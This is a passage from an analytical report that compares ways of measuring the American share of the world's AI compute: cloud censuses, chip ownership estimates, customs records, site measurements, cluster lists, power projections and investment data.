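Both figures leave out many local operators, so their match is weaker evidence than it looks. The census covers only nine providers, and the 75% excludes projects with no identified operator. The NZ Herald also reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI. In the census they run 126 of the 132 regions, or 95%, but six of the nine providers are American or Chinese, so the share was bound to be high.

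The results for Chinese companies abroad differ widely. Chinese companies run 19 of the 110 AI regions outside China, or 17%, but only 1% of the AI projects in the 775-project dataset are Chinese-operated sites outside China. The size of the sites can't explain this gap, because both figures are counts. Even if all 775 projects were AI projects, 1% would be about eight projects, compared with 19 regions. Differences in what was counted may explain part of the gap. Up to two of the 19 regions may be in the United States, which the dataset leaves out, and a few may be in Hong Kong, which the 2024 census listed separately from China. One row in the dataset can also cover several sites. Still, the search for the 775 projects probably missed most of these regions or recorded them without the AI label.

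The census has a clear advantage over press reports because it always identifies the cloud provider. It counts a Microsoft region as American even if Microsoft leases the building from a local landlord, so nobody has to decide which company to call the operator. But because it classifies regions only by provider, it can't show who could cut the power.

It also covers only compute that anyone can rent, so it leaves out government supercomputers and the data centers Meta runs for its own use. Neither census includes Oracle, which plans one cloud region in Kenya and two in Morocco. S&P Global (2026) writes that these would be the first public cloud regions in Africa outside South Africa.

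A census also goes out of date quickly. S&P Global counted 16 regions in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in February 2026, up from seven in 2021. The 2024 census found nine in the same countries, only two of which had GPUs, although the two counts may cover different providers.

The OECD's *AI compute* continues the work with automated queries to seven providers' systems. It counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region, and sorts them into four tiers by the best chip each offers. The top tier includes both Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and its much newer B300, so two zones in that tier can differ greatly. The providers still don't disclose how many chips they have, so the OECD hopes to add data on energy use and capacity.

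### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's AI compute among large companies. It avoids the problem of region size by starting from estimates of how many chips each manufacturer has sold. Some of the division is simple, such as assigning Google's chips to Google, Amazon's to Amazon, and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to operators because the company has many customers and rarely names them. But it reports that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated how that half divides among them. The analysts put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers brought in about 88% of that total in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was roughly 21%. Epoch AI uses such shares to divide the chips, after adjusting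 them slightly for the lower prices that the largest customers pay.

Epoch AI also compares the result with what the companies say they spend. Analysts' estimates gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which is implausible when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. Meta had announced plans to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, about 12.5% of estimated sales, though it never confirmed buying them.

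Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They accounted for a little over 55% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Their share of compute is higher because Google and Amazon also own the chips they design.

The rise may not continue. Nvidia reported that its other customers drove growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Broadcom also plans to sell Google's chips directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so Epoch AI will have to stop assigning all of those chips to Google. The chips sold to Anthropic would still have an American owner.

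### Why 71% is roughly a lower bound

All five companies are American, so the US government can claim jurisdiction over the compute they run, whether it is in Virginia or Malaysia. It could also claim jurisdiction over some of the remaining 29%, such as xAI's sites in Memphis, the chips of smaller American cloud companies, and any compute that foreign companies own in the United States. The share of AI compute that is either in the United States or run by American companies should therefore be at least 71%.

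The bound is only rough, because it assumes that the company that owns the chips also runs them and because it depends on analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales. It also covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. If other manufacturers' chips added 5% to the world total and none of them were American-owned or in the United States, the 71% would fall to 68%.

Smuggling probably has little effect on the bound, but it matters a great deal for estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves chips smuggled past US export controls out of its figures for China. The world total comes from manufacturers' sales, so it presumably already includes these chips under "Other", and moving them to China would leave the five companies' share unchanged. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025,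 with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

The ownership data can't be used to test the 48% figure because they don't show how much of the five companies' compute is abroad. Microsoft's share of the world total would be the same whether a tenth or half of its chips were outside the United States. The data also don't show who uses the chips.

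### Following chips through customs

Customs records can show where the chips went. In October 2026, Epoch AI released estimates based on worldwide trade data and domestic production. By these estimates, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries.

This method measures location and nothing else. A server that arrives in Malaysia counts as Malaysian compute whether Microsoft, DayOne or ByteDance runs it.

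Smuggling is a more serious problem here, because smuggled chips can appear under the wrong country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. An estimate based only on the Malaysian records would have counted those servers as being in Malaysia.

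### Measuring individual sites

In its third approach, Epoch AI examines data centers one at a time. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images. Analysts then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Building and air quality permits often list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

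The cooling equipment shows how much heat a site can remove, and nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Google's data center in Omaha, for example, has a building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. From these measurements, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost the same figure:

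144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The industry standard is three gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling, and a cooling tower ton is 4,396 watts. Power supplies and lights also produce heat, so the IT power is somewhat lower than the cooling capacity. To get a site's total power, Epoch AI multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others.

Few estimates match other evidence as closely as Omaha's. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's estimate with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because the researchers had adjusted it to fit the same data. They also calculate that 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would then usually be between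 71 and 140 MW.

Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model doesn't work for them.

Converting power to compute adds another source of error, because the analysts often have to infer the type of chip from the owner's purchases. They take the purchase data from the chip ownership estimates, which use the site measurements to estimate xAI's share, so the two datasets are not independent checks on each other.

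The database covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. By Epoch AI's published figures, the five largest, all in the United States, have 28% of that power. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute (30% to 79%). Most of the sites are American, although the analysts accept smaller sites abroad for better balance. They mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024, and can easily miss sites below 100 MW.

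The American share of this database is therefore not an estimate of the American share of the world's AI compute. Even if every site in it were in the United States, 46% coverage would show only that the country has at least 46% of AI compute. The database is more useful for checking individual projects, because it records each site's location, chip owner and sometimes user. But the users are often secret, particularly when an AI developer rents only part of a site.

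### Lists of GPU clusters

Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, which it started before the site database, is compiled mainly from public reports of the number and type of chips. The 75% American and 15% Chinese shares of AI supercomputer performance mentioned earlier come from this list. It covers only 10–20% of the world total, but its compilers believe the shares by country are broadly representative.

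Other institutions have since published similar numbers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. The share and the date both fit Epoch AI's list, so this is probably not separate confirmation. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used the list directly, with data up to July 2025. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because so little information was available.

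The list may be missing some Chinese clusters. If China had twice as much compute as listed, and the other figures were right, the American share would fall from 75% to 65%.

### Power by country

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates the power capacity of AI data centers in each country to calculate their emissions. The researchers compiled records of 9,946 data centers of all kinds. They found clear evidence of AI work at 181 of 451 candidates that showed possible signs of it. They then trained a statistical model on those 181 sites to recognize similar ones from features such as dense racks, liquid cooling and high power.

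Sites that may not run AI are weighted by the strength of the evidence that they do. For example, a data center with 5,000 racks that typically use 20 kW each has 100 MW of IT power. If its weight is 0.6, it adds 60 MW to its country's total. The weight doesn't measure how much of a site's work is AI, so a confirmed site that also runs ordinary cloud services counts in full, and the totals include some computing unrelated to AI.

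Xie and colleagues found 13.8 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2024, of which 9.2 GW, or 67%, was in the United States. Based on published plans, they expect 48.5 GW by 2030, with 73% in the United States. The four largest campuses, all in the United States, make up 10.1 GW of the 2030 figure. Without them, the American share would be 66%.

The 2030 projection for China, 2.5 GW or 5% of the world total, looks much too low. At $38 billion per gigawatt, even half of the $295 billion that the Chinese government is reportedly preparing to spend on data centers would pay for 3.9 GW. Chinese chips also tend to deliver less compute per megawatt, so China's share of power should be higher than its share of compute, which is about 10% based on customs data. The projection includes only published plans, and Chinese operators publish few of theirs.

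Electricity use offers a rough measure by company. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the data centers of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple used about 118 TWh worldwide in 2024. That is about 28% of the 415 TWh that the paper cites from the International Energy Agency for all the world's data centers. The six companies' share of AI compute is much higher, because the 415 TWh includes facilities such as banks' server rooms and small web hosts. The 28% also leaves out all other American operators, including landlords such as Equinix.

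### Counting investment across borders

Foreign investment statistics are the most similar measure to the 775-project dataset, since both add up announced sums. The commercial databases behind UNCTAD's figures record each announced project's investor, the investor's home country, the host country, the industry and the expected cost. Adding up the costs by home country shows where the money comes from.

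The figures count only investment from abroad. They include what Google spends on a data center in India, but not what an Indian company spends on one there. They can therefore show how foreign investment in a country's data centers is divided among investors, but not what share of those data centers is foreign.

Based on the UNCTAD figures given earlier, American investors account for about 31% of the cross-border data center investment announced outside the United States in 2025, if the national totals cover only data centers.

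A comparable share can be calculated from the 775 projects by leaving out domestic operators and projects with no identified operator. American companies account for 48 of the remaining 49 percentage points, or about 98%. The difference between 98% and 31% is too large to have a single cause. Investors from the Gulf, China and Canada have become much more active since 2024, and the two figures also describe different roles. If a Canadian fund pays for a campus that Microsoft leases, the money is Canadian in the investment statistics, while Richardson and colleagues would probably count the project as American.

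Central banks compile official statistics on foreign direct investment from actual payments, so these statistics would avoid counting projects that never get built. But they seldom separate data centers from other industries, and they often assign money to the country it last passed through, so an American company that invests through a Dutch subsidiary can appear as a Dutch investor.

### Comparing the American shares

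| Method | What is American | Unit | Date | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 775 projects | Operator, outside the US | Investment value | Up to 2024 | 48% (AI: 56%) |
| Cloud census | Location | AI regions | End of 2024 | 20% |
| Cloud census | Provider, worldwide | AI regions | End of 2024 | 66% |
| Cloud census | Provider, outside the US | AI regions | End of 2024 | 59% |
| Chip ownership | Owner (five companies) | H100e | End of 2025 | 71% |
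| Customs data | Location | AI compute | Since 2022 | 72% |
| GPU clusters | Location | Peak performance | March 2025 | 75% |
| AI data center power | Location | Power capacity | 2024 | 67% |
| Electricity use | Operator (six companies) | Electricity, all data centers | 2024 | 28% |
| Foreign investment | Investor, outside the US | Announced cross-border sums | 2025 | About 31% |

The methods agree best on location. Customs records, lists of clusters and power estimates use largely different evidence, and all put between two thirds and three quarters of AI capacity in the United States. If American sites have newer chips, the American share of power should be somewhat lower than the American share of compute. With 67% of the power and 1.3 times as much compute per megawatt as other countries, the United States would have about 73% of the compute.

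The census figure of 20% for location doesn't contradict this, because the census counts regions regardless of size. If the compute that cloud companies rent out were distributed like AI compute in general, the average American region would have about ten times as much as the average region elsewhere. The real ratio is probably lower, because the American total also includes large private sites such as xAI's.

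The location figure (72%) and the ownership figure (71%) are close by coincidence. The location figure includes foreign-owned chips in the United States, and the ownership figure includes American-owned chips in Ireland or Japan.

Customs data also allow a new estimate of how much AI compute the US government could claim, either because it is in the United States or because an American company operates it. The total is the 72% in the United States plus the American-operated part of the 18% that is in neither the United States nor China. If American companies operate 56% of that 18%, matching their share of AI investment, the total is 82%. If they operate 75%, their share where the operator is known, the total is about 86%. Both totals are consistent with the lower bound of 71% and slightly above the 80% that Richardson and colleagues estimate for AI data centers. Their 76% estimate covers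 data centers of all kinds, so it should be lower than estimates for AI data centers alone.

There is less evidence on American operators abroad. The census and the investment data give similar shares, but neither is weighted by compute, and no other method separates American-run sites abroad from those at home. Adding up the compute of the foreign sites in Epoch AI's database by operator would come closest to a direct measurement, and would work better once the database covers more of those sites.

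The measures disagree about China, and differences in definition can't explain why. China's share of the world's AI capacity is about 10% by customs data and 15% by the list of clusters, but only 5% in the power projection for 2030. Chinese companies run 17% of the AI cloud regions outside China but have almost none of the AI investment in the 775-project dataset. Looking up the 19 Chinese-run regions abroad in that dataset would take an afternoon and show whether they are missing, recorded without a cost, or not labeled as AI.
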